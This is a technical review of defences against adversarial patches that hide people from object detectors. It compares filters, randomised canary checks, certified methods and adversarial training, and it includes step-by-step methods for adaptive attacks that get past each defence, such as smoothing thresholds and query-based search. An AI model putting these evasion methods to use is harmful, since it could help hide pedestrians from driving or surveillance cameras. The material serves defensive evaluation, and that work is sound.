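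Tarchoun and colleagues found that natural-looking patches still have high entropy, and report that Jedi reversed up to 76% of successful attacks that used them. However, in their own results on INRIA, Jedi accurately located only 38.80% of such patches, compared with 73.11% for LGS, where accurate means an IoU above 0.5 between the mask and the patch. Jedi may not need to cover a patch fully to disable it, but 38.80% is far below the 90% average detection rate in the paper's summary.

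### When the defence removes an honest picture

Band shirts, shop posters and logos on vans can all have the properties these defences use to find patches. Removing a poster from a wall usually does little harm, unless the detector misclassifies the resulting black block as a TV. Removing the print on a person's chest is worse because it has the same effect as a plain grey patch and could make the detector miss someone who wasn't trying to evade it.

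Clean accuracy can hide the harm done when a defence mistakes printed clothes for patches. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera in a day and 3% of them wear bold prints. If the defence blacks out half of those prints and the detector then misses a fifth of the wearers, it misses 30 people, all of them in printed clothes. Few evaluators would notice the loss because it is only 0.3% of the total. An operator can check for this problem by running the defence on footage without patches and counting how often it masks anything.

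SAC's search rule makes it sensitive to small mistakes. With the published settings, four adjacent pixels marked in error are enough to black out a block of 48 by 48 pixels in an otherwise unmarked image. SAC's mAP is unchanged on COCO and xView, which suggests that the segmenter seldom makes such mistakes on those datasets. It may make more of them on a shopping street, which contains more posters and logos than most test photographs.

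Digital watermarking, an older defence for classifiers, alters the area of an image that most influences the classifier's answer, whether or not the image contains a patch. On attacked images that area is usually the patch, but on clean images it is the real object. Naseer and colleagues measured 67.70% accuracy with this defence on images with a small patch, but only 52.77% on images without one.

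A defence can also use its mask to raise an alert and leave the image unchanged. *SpaNN* describes a version of Jedi that runs the model on both the original and the repaired image, and reports an attack if the outputs differ. A harmless poster therefore triggers an alert only if removing it changes the output. This method requires a second run of the model for every image.

### Placement and running cost

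JPEG compression, LGS, Jedi, SAC, PAD, NutNet and DIFFender work on the image alone, so an operator can run them on images before they reach any detector, including one whose weights the manufacturer keeps secret. The defences differ in what the operator needs beforehand.

| Defence | Needed beforehand | What reaches the detector |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, LGS | Only a few settings | The image with fine detail removed or busy areas darkened |
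| Jedi | Entropy of clean images, examples of patch shapes | The image with the patch filled in from its surroundings |
| SAC | Many images with patches | The image with black blocks |
| PAD | A general segmentation model | The image with whole regions blacked out |
| NutNet | An autoencoder trained on ordinary images | The image with suspicious blocks masked |
| DIFFender | A diffusion model | The image with the patch area repainted |

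Training SAC as Liu and colleagues did requires the weights of a detector to compute the first patches, but this can be a different detector from the one the operator uses. When they placed a segmenter trained using Faster R-CNN before SSD, without retraining the segmenter, SSD's mAP on clean images fell only from 44.5% to 44.4%. Digital watermarking needs access to the model it protects because it has to work out which pixels influence the model's output. Ad-YOLO is not an input-level defence because it changes the detector's weights to recognise patches as an extra class.

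Zheng and colleagues measured running times per image of 44 milliseconds for SAC, 71 milliseconds for NutNet and about 30 seconds for PAD. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.6 metres in the time SAC takes, 1 metre with NutNet and more than 400 metres with PAD, so PAD could check stored footage but not a live view of the road. Small cameras have far less computing power than research computers, and *PatchBlock* (2026) proposes a lightweight defence for them.

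SAC runs quickly, but training it takes a lot of computation. For COCO, the first stage took about three hours on one graphics card, and the second took eight hours on ten. An operator who retrains the segmenter for each new kind of patch has to repeat much of this training.

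## Input-level defences against attackers who know them

An attacker who has a detector's weights but does not know about its defence loses much of his advantage. In a 2025 benchmark, the best defences raised the average AP for people under attack from about 31% to 76%. If he also knows the defence, simple filters such as JPEG compression and LGS give almost no protection. A few defences have stayed effective in adaptive tests, but some of those tests may have been too weak to be good evidence.

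### When the attacker knows only the detector

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng and colleagues tried to replace the inconsistent tests of earlier papers with a common benchmark. They compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, from YOLOv2 to the transformer Deformable DETR. Their 13 attacks include three versions of T-SEA and two of a single texture attack, so there are fewer than 13 distinct methods. They ran eight attacks on all 11 detectors and the other five on one or two detectors each, which gave 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO.

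They measured AP for people, attack success rate, running time, and the overlap between the defence's mask and the real patch. The overlap was a poor guide to protection. NAPGuard, a network trained to find patches, located them most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet.

Two of the 11 defences are certified. The table shows how the other nine performed against hiding attacks, with every patch computed from the weights of the detector under test. The "lowest" column gives the worst result for any combination of attack and detector in the main comparison.

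| Defence | Mean AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack | AP without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | – | 92.70% |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% |
| LGS (modified) | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12% | 26.59% | 92.69% |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% |
| Jedi | 58.85% | 18.96% | 87.86% |
| Zmask | 56.71% | 6.43% | 90.99% |
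| DIFFender | 56.23% | 11.98% | 86.55% |

Like Ad-YOLO, Zmask is not an input-level defence, because it reads the detector's internal features.

The LGS and DIFFender rows need caveats from the benchmark's appendix. Zheng and colleagues found that most current patches are too smooth for LGS to remove by darkening busy areas, so they used LGS only to find the patch and then erased it as they did for the other defences. The 71.58% is therefore the result for a modified version of LGS. Zheng and colleagues also had to rebuild DIFFender from incomplete code, which may have made it weaker than the original.

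A creating attack made YOLOv2 report people who were not there. NutNet and PAD both lowered the AP for these false people from 35.43% to zero, while Ad-YOLO left it at 35.13%.

An attacker who happens to use the right patch can beat some of these defences without knowing anything about them. SAC's AP was only 4.17% against the rectangular pattern from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, which predates SAC. Against the same pattern, PAD's AP was 59.04% and NutNet's was 64.14%. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection of patches, which did not include this one, its AP rose to 71.29%. SAC's weakness here came from its training examples, and an attacker could have found it by trying old patches.

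### How to build an adaptive attack

The ordinary attack runs a patched image through the detector and follows the person score back to the patch pixels. An adaptive attack inserts the defence between the image and the detector and minimises

L(P) = mean of D(F(x, t, P, r)) + λ · S(P)

together with the usual printing penalties. F is the patched image after the defence has processed it, and r stands for any random choices the defence makes. D is the highest person score the detector then returns. S measures whatever the defence uses to recognise a patch, and λ sets how much weight that gets.

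Some steps in the defence may have a gradient of zero, such as SAC's rule of marking a pixel if its patch probability q is above 0.5. Lowering q from 0.7 to 0.6 changes nothing in the output. For the gradient calculation, the attacker can replace this threshold with a smooth curve such as

M = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(q − 0.5)</sup>)

where M is how much of the pixel the defence removes. At q = 0.7, M is 0.88, and at q = 0.6 it is 0.73. The attacker now has a slope to follow, and he still checks each finished patch against the real threshold. A simpler version, the straight-through estimator, keeps the real threshold in the forward pass and treats it as if it had passed q through unchanged when computing the gradient.

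If the defence is randomised, the attacker draws a new random value r in each round, just as they draw a new tilt and brightness for the patch.

The penalty S is useful when the attacker cannot get good gradients through the defence, because it requires only an understanding of what the defence measures. The attacker penalises abrupt changes between pixels against LGS, high entropy against Jedi, and a high patch probability against SAC.

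A patch that satisfies the defence is less effective against the detector. In the toy example, 128 pixels each lowered the person's logit by 0.025, just enough to hide the person. Suppose that staying below the defence's limit reduces each pixel's contribution to 0.015. The 128 pixels then lower the logit by only 1.92, the confidence stays at 0.54, and the detector still reports the person. The attacker needs 214 pixels, two thirds more than before. Unlike a defence that only blocks gradients, which is useless once the attacker finds a way around the block, a defence that weakens patches in this way has some value even if the attacker knows everything about it.

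### When the attacker knows both

Liu and colleagues tested the same defences against attackers who knew them and attackers who did not, so their results are the clearest measure of how much keeping a filter secret helps. The attacker had the weights of Faster R-CNN in both cases. When the attacker also knew the defence, they computed gradients for JPEG, LGS and spatial smoothing, which blurs the image slightly, as if the filter had returned its input unchanged. For SAC they used the straight-through estimator. The figures are mAP with patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

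| Defence | COCO, defence unknown | COCO, defence known | xView, defence unknown | xView, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 14.4% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| JPEG | 37.2% | 18.0% | 15.9% | 8.3% |
| Spatial smoothing | 38.1% | 17.5% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| LGS | 35.2% | 15.9% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| SAC | 45.0% | 44.0% | 23.2% | 22.1% |

On COCO, LGS restored 21 points of mAP when the attacker did not know about the defence, but only 1.5 points when the attacker did. Almost all of its benefit depended on secrecy, and about the simplest attack available was enough to remove that benefit.

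SAC looks very different in this table, losing only one point. But four years later, Zheng and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks easily bypass it. Their appendix explains how they attacked each defence. They plotted the results without stating the values, so the last column gives their description.

| Defence | How they adapted the attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Attack from the SAC paper | Easily bypassed |
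| NutNet | Attack from the NutNet paper | Affected more than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | Attack from the DIFFender paper | Affected less than NutNet |
| Jedi, Zmask | Attacks from their own papers | Relatively robust |
| NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO | Defence's output added to the loss | Affected |
| LGS | Smoothness added to the loss | More easily bypassed |
| PAD | Patch made to match its surroundings | Largely unaffected |

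The result for DIFFender is weaker evidence in its favour than it may seem. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the randomness of the diffusion model, which makes the attack harder to train. But DIFFender had the lowest mean AP of the nine defences before attackers adapted to it, so its AP had less room to fall than NutNet's. An attacker can also average over the randomness, although each sample requires running a large diffusion model.

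Zheng and colleagues give a better reason for Jedi and Zmask. Both measure properties that seem to make a patch effective, namely high entropy and unusually strong activity inside the detector. A patch without these properties gets past the defence but does less damage, as in the toy example with 214 pixels.

#### Why the two tests of SAC disagree

Both groups used the attack from SAC's own paper, so the difference must come from how they applied it. Liu and colleagues computed a separate patch for each image, placed it at random and optimised it for 200 steps. In principle this is stronger than Zheng and colleagues' single patch for all images. However, Liu and colleagues also trained SAC's segmenter on patches made by much the same optimisation, without the smoothness penalty that printable patches need. Under their adaptive attack on COCO, mAP was 18.7% with the segmenter alone. Training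 the segmenter against patches designed to fool it raised this to 40.5%, and completing the patch's outline raised it to 44.0%. Most of the resistance therefore came from training on patches similar to those in the test.

Other groups' results fit this explanation. Jing and colleagues tested SAC against T-SEA on INRIA without adapting the attack, and SAC raised mAP only from 17.05% to 17.60%. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), Feng, Li and colleagues at Renmin University of China retrained SAC on patches from two attack methods. They measured how well it spotted attacked images using F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect method. SAC scored 0.828 on the combinations of attack and detector it had trained on and 0.037 on others.

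Faint patches are another gap in SAC's training. *IAP* (2025) reports that a patch designed to be hard for people to see got past SAC every time, while the best rival patch did so 11.6% of the time. The attacker computed the patch on the undefended model and then ran it through the defence. The test used an image classifier, and such a faint pattern may not survive printing. Liu and colleagues had also found that SAC became less effective as patches became fainter, though it still helped.

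SAC's adaptive score of 44.0% was measured against one family of patches, so it may not hold against every attacker who knows SAC.

### Is PAD robust, or was the attack weak?

Among defences that find and mask patches, Zheng and colleagues found that only PAD was largely unaffected by their adaptive attack. They attribute this to the complexity of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which PAD uses to outline regions, and to PAD's reliance on differences in meaning between a patch and its surroundings.

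The appendix gives reason for caution. Zheng and colleagues did not attack through PAD because they considered SAM's gradients impossible to trace. They instead constrained the patch to match its surroundings in content and image quality, hoping that PAD would fail to detect it. This is the penalty S without the defence in the chain. It restricts the patch heavily, and the attacker cannot learn from the optimisation which restrictions are needed to evade PAD.

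SAM is a neural network with published weights, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. The thresholds and filters around SAM are harder to differentiate, but the attacker can replace them with smooth approximations. He could also train a small network to imitate PAD's masks and attack that instead, or use a query-based search, which needs no gradients. A search that runs PAD 10,000 times at 30 seconds per image would take about 83 hours on one machine, or a few hours on 30.

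An attacker might not need to get past PAD, because it tends to mistake people for patches. A print that makes PAD black out the person wearing it hides them just as effectively as one that fools the detector. Making the patch blend in, as Zheng and colleagues did, hinders this attack.

#### The argument that adapting to PAD is impractical

Jing and colleagues, who developed PAD, discuss adaptive attacks in their supplement but do not test them. They argue that an adaptive patch would have to match both the image quality and the content of its surroundings. Quality varies with the camera and compression, and content varies with the position in the scene, so the attacker would need a new patch for each image and position and could not print one in advance. A patch that blends in this well would also be unlikely to fool the detector.

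The first requirement should matter less for printed patches, because the camera compresses them along with the scene. Jing and colleagues' tests on photographs of such patches support this. When PAD used differences in quality as well as content, instead of content alone, the attacker's success rate fell from 3.03% to 2.27% on Faster R-CNN but rose slightly on YOLOv3 and YOLOv8n. All the rates were so low that the comparison is rough.

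The second requirement does constrain an attacker who puts a poster on an unfamiliar wall. But someone who wears the patch controls much of what surrounds it, because he can print the rest of the shirt to match. PAD raised mAP from 43.51% to 79.83% against a repeating texture for clothing, but that texture was not designed to defeat PAD.

#### A later attack on PAD

Cao and colleagues tested P3A against PAD in August 2025. They computed the patches on YOLOv2 and did not report adapting the attack to PAD. The table shows their practical attack success rate, the share of images with at least one person completely hidden.

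| Dataset | Without PAD | With PAD |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA (pedestrians) | 23.25% | 18.02% |
| KITTI (driving) | 38.37% | 50.68% |
| BDD100K (driving) | 60.04% | 57.32% |
| nuImages (driving) | 54.44% | 48.05% |
| A2D2 (driving) | 43.12% | 48.40% |

The attack succeeded in 49% of images without PAD and 51% with it, averaged over the four driving datasets. Cao and colleagues found that PAD often missed the small patches in these high-resolution images or detected only part of them, and sometimes blacked out buildings behind pedestrians. The benchmark used images of 416 by 416 pixels, so its good results for PAD may not carry over to driving cameras.

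PAD's adaptive result therefore shows only that one indirect attack failed, which does not establish that PAD is robust. On road scenes, an attacker may not need to adapt to it.

### Secrets that change with every image

Feng and colleagues built a defence that keeps only a random choice secret. It adds two types of defensive patch, both named after birds, to the image and then runs the detector a second time.

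A *canary* is a small picture of an object that seldom appears in the scene, such as a zebra. The defender optimises its pixels so that the detector recognises it in an ordinary image but misses it when an adversarial patch is nearby. A *woodpecker* counteracts the adversarial patch, so that the detector again finds the person the patch was hiding.

The system

1. runs the detector and looks for candidate boxes that score too low to report but above 0.05 (0.075 for Faster R-CNN), since a hiding attack usually leaves such traces;
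2. accepts the image as harmless if it finds none;
3. places a canary at or near each box, runs the detector again, and raises an alarm if any canary is missing;
4. otherwise does the same with a woodpecker, and raises an alarm if a new person appears.

The detector's weights stay unchanged, but the operator needs access to them to optimise the defensive patches, and also needs access to the low-scoring boxes. A buyer of a closed camera can access neither the weights nor those boxes.

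The combined method had an F1 of 0.964 over five detectors against attacks that were not adapted to it, and took about 0.1 seconds per image. It raised a false alarm on 5.5% of harmless images. At that rate, a camera checking one frame per second would raise about 200 false alarms an hour, so an operator would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

#### The defence-aware tests

Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector, the code and every defensive patch, but not the system's random choice for the current image. When the defensive patch is a canary, the attacker optimises a patch to hide the person while keeping the canary visible, summing the loss over all the canaries the system might use. Feng and colleagues made such patches for 488 images, using YOLOv8 as the detector.

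| Defence | Possible patterns | Images in which the attack got through | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One canary, fixed position | 1 | 338 (69%) | 381 hours |
| Three canaries, two positions | 6 | 0 | 906 hours |
| One woodpecker, fixed position | 1 | 228 (47%) | 333 hours |
| Woodpecker, two positions | 2 | 0 | 434 hours |

A fixed defensive patch thus fails about as badly as other defences the attacker knows. Choosing the patch's position at random from two options appears to stop the attack completely, which is a surprisingly large effect given that the attacker lacks only one bit of information.

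The zeros probably count only patches that beat every possible pattern, which is how Feng and colleagues describe complete evasion. An attacker facing one random choice should do better than zero. He could use the patches that beat the left-hand woodpecker and ignore the right-hand one. The system would choose the left half the time, so he would expect to get through in about 114 of the 488 images. Against six canary patterns, patches made for one of them would get through in about 56. If Feng and colleagues did count single random choices, their attack did worse than one that ignores most of the defence, which would mean it was poorly optimised.

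The computing times also give some reason for doubt, because the attack on two woodpeckers may have run for fewer steps than the attack on one. Each step takes about twice the work, but the whole run took only 30% longer. Feng and colleagues also adapted a natural-looking patch to 200 images, and none got past either random version.

Randomness helps more on video than on the single images used for these figures. If a patch beats only one of two patterns and the system picks a pattern at random for each frame, the patch gets through one frame half the time but ten frames in a row only about once in a thousand. Keeping the detector secret doesn't give this advantage, because a patch that works on it in one frame often works in the next.

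#### If the patterns leak

A leak of the canaries and woodpeckers should not matter much, since the tests already assume that the attacker has them. The random choice is harder to steal because the defence makes it only when an image arrives. But if a manufacturer saves effort by giving each camera one permanent pattern, or if an attacker can predict the random numbers, the defence is no better than the fixed version, which failed in 47% to 69% of images.

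Better averaging defeated the random resizing of images and remains a threat. Canaries make it harder because the attacker must both hide the person and leave the canary visible in every pattern. But with only two or six patterns, a more patient attacker might find a patch that does both. More patterns would make this harder without slowing the defence, since the system still uses only one at a time.

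The attacker can also avoid the test by pushing every candidate box below 0.05, so that the system never places a canary. In 40 trials this required patches with an average area 1.05 times that of the person, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary hiding patch. Feng and colleagues consider such patches impractical, but their search enlarged each patch by 10% whenever optimisation failed, so smaller patches might also have worked. In one example the patch covered 81% of the area of a child, which is closer to the size of a full outfit than a badge, so an attacker might be able to wear it as clothing.

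### Does hiding the detector still help?

The toy example suggests that keeping the model confidential still helps when the attacker knows the defence. Without a defence, the attacker needed 128 pixels with the real model and 640 with a substitute. A known defence that weakens each pixel's effect to 0.015 raises these numbers to 214 with the real model and 1,067 with the substitute. The two obstacles multiply because the defence reduces the effect of each pixel and using a substitute loses much of the effect that remains.

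Real detectors may behave differently. An attacker can get a patch past a filter such as LGS or SAC without knowing anything about the detector behind it, because the filter works on the image alone. Only fooling the detector depends on transfer. In Huang and colleagues' tests without a defence, using a substitute model weakened the attack by 0 to 60 points of mAP, depending on the substitute. If a defence forces the attacker to make smoother or plainer patches, these could transfer worse because they are weaker, or better because they rely less on one model's quirks.

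The main experiments of Liu, Zheng and Feng and their colleagues do not settle this, because their adaptive attackers always have the detector's weights. Liu and colleagues also photographed printed patches from an attacker who used substitute detectors and ignored SAC, but these tests differ from the others in almost every respect. None of the three groups reports results for an attacker who knows the defence but must guess the detector, which is the most relevant case for a manufacturer that keeps its weights private and uses a published filter.

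The missing test would be straightforward because Zheng and colleagues have released their code and patches for 11 detectors. An evaluator could compute adaptive patches against YOLOv5 with NutNet, test them on YOLOv8 with NutNet, and compare the results with those of adaptive patches computed directly against YOLOv8 with NutNet. Repeating both runs with patches not adapted to NutNet would cover all four combinations of source detector and adaptation.

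### What adapting costs

These attacks need little computation. Feng and colleagues' attack on a fixed canary took about 47 minutes per patch on a single consumer graphics card. The main requirement has been an expert's time, because someone has to read the defence, find its weak step and choose a loss that exploits it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate this work.

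AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can break published defences against adversarial examples without human help. Their agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises for students but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. The defences protect image classifiers, mostly against faint noise, so the rates do not apply directly to patch filters. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty lay in untangling research code, so a defence would lose that protection once someone cleaned up its code.

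Those rates are also more than a year old, and AI systems have become much better at programming since. Adapting an attack is therefore taking less effort, which weakens the protection of operators who rely on that effort to keep attackers out.

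## Certified detection and adversarial training

Certified defences and adversarial training do not rely on secrecy, so operators can use them even if they assume that attackers know both the detector and the defence and have time to adapt. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every patch within stated limits, including patches nobody has designed yet. Adversarial training changes the detector's weights to make patches less effective, but it comes with no proof.

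### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate guarantees that no patch up to a stated size, in any of a stated set of positions, can hide a particular object in a particular image, whatever the patch's pixels are. Because there are too many possible patches to check one by one, the proof bounds how much of the detector's calculation a patch can influence, then shows that the rest is enough to find the object. Having the weights doesn't help an attacker hide a certified object with such a patch, because the proof covers every choice of pixels.

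Certified recall is the share of objects in a labelled test set that have a certificate. If it is 18%, no attack within the limits can hide those objects. The other 82% have no such proof, though some may still be safe. Certified recall is therefore a lower bound on recall under any attack within the limits. AP measured under a particular attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack might reduce it.

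Computing a certificate requires the unattacked image and the object's true bounding box, which an operator doesn't have for live footage. The operator knows how often the defence protects objects like those in the test set, but not whether it protects the person now in front of the camera.

### DetectorGuard

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, presented what they describe as the first provable defence for detectors against hiding attacks. It uses an image classifier to check whether the detector has missed anything. The system

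1. runs an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, and stores its boxes;
2. runs a second network that classifies small windows of the image as an object or background;
3. marks the places where any object class scores highly, and ignores which class it is;
4. erases the marks inside each of the detector's boxes, since those boxes explain them;
5. raises an alarm if a cluster of marks is left, and otherwise returns the detector's boxes.

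The second network is hard to fool because each of its features depends on a piece of the image only 33 pixels wide. A patch p pixels wide can therefore affect at most

(p + r − 1) / s

features in each direction, rounded up, where r is the width of that piece and s is the distance between neighbouring pieces. With a patch of 32 pixels and pieces 8 pixels apart, this gives 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 features in an image of 416 by 416 pixels. The system also replaces negative scores with zero. An attacker can erase the evidence for an object in those 64 features, but cannot create negative evidence to cancel out the rest.

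To certify an object, the researchers set the affected scores to zero for each possible patch position and check that a cluster of marks remains. If one remains for every position, an attacker who hides the object from the detector triggers the alarm. The attacker can avoid the alarm only if the detector returns a box that overlaps the object, though that box may have the wrong class.

If the classifier misses an object that the detector finds, DetectorGuard keeps the detection, so the classifier's mistakes do little harm on ordinary images. Adding DetectorGuard to YOLOv4 lowered AP from 73.6% to 73.4% on COCO, from 92.9% to 92.4% on VOC (a similar set of photographs), and from 93.1% to 92.4% on KITTI's driving images. But the mistakes do limit how many objects can be certified. Even with a hypothetical detector that made no errors on clean images, only 28.6% of VOC objects had a certificate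 against distant patches, and 8.3% against patches on the object.

### ObjectSeeker

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) runs an ordinary detector, without the special classifier, on many copies of the image, each with everything on one side of a straight line masked. It normally uses 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and makes two copies per line, one for each side, so the detector processes 120 masked copies as well as the original. Any line that doesn't cross the patch gives one copy without it. The defence doesn't require knowing where the patch is, what shape it has, or which copies are free of it.

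#### A patch in columns 300 to 360

Suppose an image is 640 by 640 pixels, with columns and rows numbered from 0. The lines are 21 pixels apart (640 / 31, rounded up), so they lie at 21, 42, 63 and so on up to 630. A patch covers columns 300 to 360 and rows 260 to 320, just under 1% of the image. The table shows which masks remove the patch.

| Masked area | Lines that remove the whole patch | Copies | Largest area left visible |
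|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | 378 to 630 | 13 | Columns 378 to 639 |
| Right of the line | 21 to 294 | 14 | Columns 0 to 293 |
| Above the line | 336 to 630 | 15 | Rows 336 to 639 |
| Below the line | 21 to 252 | 12 | Rows 0 to 251 |

The vertical lines at 315, 336 and 357 cut through the patch, so both copies for each line still contain part of it. Of the 120 copies, 54 are free of the patch.

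A car in columns 80 to 220 is still easy to detect, because when ObjectSeeker masks everything from column 294 to the right edge, it hides the patch and leaves the whole car visible.

A person who wears the patch is harder to protect. Suppose this person's box covers columns 280 to 379 and rows 200 to 499. The vertical lines leave at most 14 columns of the person on one side of the patch or 2 on the other, too few to recognise anyone. Masking everything above row 336 leaves 164 of the person's 300 rows, roughly from the waist down. Masking everything below row 252 leaves the top 52 rows, mainly the head. The defence still detects the person if the detector recognises either part with enough confidence, which meant at least 0.8 in the VOC tests with the detector YOLOR.

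#### Merging the boxes

The masked copies produce many partial boxes for each object, which ObjectSeeker has to merge without letting the attacker interfere. It keeps every box from the original image. It then deletes any box from a masked copy if a box of the same class from the original covers more than 60% of it. Finally, it groups the remaining boxes that overlap strongly and merges each group into one box.

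An attacker controls the result on the original image, so he could try to create a false "person" box there that covers just over 60% of the good box and causes ObjectSeeker to delete it. However, that false box must then overlap the person too. The final output always contains a box that covers more than this share of the person:

(0.6 × area of the good box − its area outside the person's box) / area of the person's box

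In the example, the person's box has 100 × 300 = 30,000 pixels. If the good box fits the visible lower body exactly, it has 100 × 164 = 16,400 pixels, and the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 16,400 / 30,000, or 33%. If the good box is 150 pixels wide, it has 24,600 pixels, of which 8,200 are outside the person's box. The guaranteed share is then (0.6 × 24,600 − 8,200) / 30,000, or 22%.

In the main tests, any share above zero counts as success, but the person is certified only if the defence succeeds for every position the patch could take. If a patch across the hips leaves no half of the body that the detector recognises, the person has no certificate against patches worn on the body, even though the patch on the chest would fail.

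### Certified recall, accuracy and running time

Xiang and colleagues tested both defences with YOLOR and a square patch covering 1% of the image. "Far" patches are more than about a tenth of the image away from the object, "over" patches overlap its box, and "close" patches are in between. To keep the comparison fair, the results in the table do not depend on whether the final box has the right class, because DetectorGuard cannot certify the class.

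| Dataset and defence | AP without a patch, undefended → defended | Certified recall, far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 94.3% → 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 94.3% → 93.2% | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 70.3% → 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 70.3% → 69.8% | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| KITTI, DetectorGuard | 93.2% → 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
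| KITTI, ObjectSeeker | 93.2% → 93.0% | 82.6% | 49.0% | 10.3% |

The certified recalls are measured at confidence thresholds where the defended detector finds 80% of objects in clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% in clean COCO images. ObjectSeeker's certified recall of 82.6% on KITTI can exceed the 80% clean recall because a certificate requires only some overlap with the object, while an ordinary detection requires an IoU of at least 0.5. Also requiring the correct class lowers ObjectSeeker's certified recall by about 3 points on VOC and COCO and by almost nothing on KITTI.

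The last column is the most relevant to someone wearing a printed shirt, and there ObjectSeeker guarantees detection for only 10% to 22% of objects. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because 47.2% of COCO objects and 9.7% of VOC objects are smaller than the patch, and no defence could find an object that the patch covers completely.

DetectorGuard is the faster of the two. Xiang and Mittal ran it with YOLOv4 on two graphics cards and measured 54 milliseconds per image on VOC, 66 on COCO and 56 on KITTI, compared with 54 to 56 for YOLOv4 alone. On a single card, the time roughly doubles.

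ObjectSeeker with 10 lines in each direction took 771 milliseconds per VOC image on one GPU and 117 on eight. Halving the image size to 640 pixels cut the eight-GPU time to 40 milliseconds, and certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%. Halving it again lowered certified recall to 41.2%. The standard 30 lines need about three times as many detector runs. If an operator has less than 20 times the computation of the detector alone available, DetectorGuard gives more certificates. ObjectSeeker is therefore better suited to a server that checks stored video than to a street camera.

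### Limits of the certificates

A certified box may touch only a small part of the object. Cao and colleagues would still count this as a success for the defense, because they consider a person hidden only if no box touches them. But a robot that has to steer around the person needs a box that covers more of them. Xiang and colleagues averaged ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC over increasingly strict requirements for how much of the object the box must cover. The average was 34.5% for far patches but only 4.35% for patches over the object.

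The box could also be far too large, since a box that fills the image covers every object in it. A second version of ObjectSeeker certifies an IoU of at least 0.5, but only against patches far from the object. It achieved 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

The standard certificates also assume a single patch. Suppose two people on opposite sides of an image wear patches, and a third person stands between them. Every vertical mask that removes both patches also removes the third person. If the patches are at chest height, the horizontal masks that remove them leave only heads or legs visible. *DisPatch* reports that ObjectSeeker performed significantly worse in tests where most images contained several patches.

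Combining two masks in each copy can remove two patches. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, and measured 51.7% for far, 24.6% for close and 5.1% for over patches. They checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates rather than proofs. The number of copies also grows quickly, since 40 masks give 820 combinations of two.

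As patches get larger, certified recall falls gradually if they are over the object and hardly at all if they are elsewhere. No such certificate can cover clothing worn over the whole body, because any mask that removed the clothing would also hide the whole person.

Both certificates cover only hiding attacks. Attackers can still make the detector report people who are not there, and ObjectSeeker gives them more chances to do so because a confident false box in any masked copy can reach the output.

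Another weakness of DetectorGuard's certificate is that it allows the system to raise an alarm instead of finding the object. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could then hand control back to the driver, but an attacker who wants to disrupt the system could trigger the alarm on purpose. With YOLOv4, DetectorGuard also raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean KITTI images, which would be about 60 an hour at one frame per second.

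Certified detection has received less attention than the patch-removal defences. *DisPatch* still used ObjectSeeker as the certified defence in its comparison in September 2025. In their paper on the training method PBCAT, Li and colleagues left certified methods out of their comparison because they consider them slow and limited to tiny changes. ObjectSeeker is slow, but it allows any change to the pixels inside the patch. The works Li and colleagues cite for the limit to tiny changes concern faint noise.

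ObjectSeeker is also an input-level defence, but it does not share the weakness of filters such as LGS against attackers who know them. It applies the same masks to every image and does not have to recognise the patch, so an attacker cannot evade it by disguising the patch. An operator could measure its certified recall even with a closed detector, as long as the detector accepts masked images and returns boxes with scores.

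### Training against the worst patch

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has added the most damaging patch to each image:

min<sub>θ</sub> mean of [ max<sub>P</sub> L(θ; x with P, y) ]

θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its true boxes and P for the patch. L is the detector's training loss, which rises when it misses or misplaces an object. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's.

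Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.2 on clean images and 3.0 under the worst patch, while another has losses of 0.3 and 1.1. Ordinary training selects the first set, while adversarial training selects the second despite its slightly higher loss on clean images.

Solving the inner problem properly would require computing a new patch, over hundreds of steps, for every training image, and doing so again each time the weights change. Developers therefore use an approximation that takes less compute, and the detector's robustness depends on how well that approximation represents real attacks.

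### PBCAT

Li and colleagues' method works on each batch of training images as follows.

1. It selects about half of the objects and places a square near the centre of each, with sides 28% as long as the diagonal of the object's box. The exact position is random, because the detector could otherwise learn to use the patch as a clue to the box.
2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 in which the gradient is largest.
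3. It changes the pixels in those squares by up to a quarter of their full range, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It adds faint noise to the entire image, changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255.
5. It updates the weights, then repeats the process on the same images, eight times in all.

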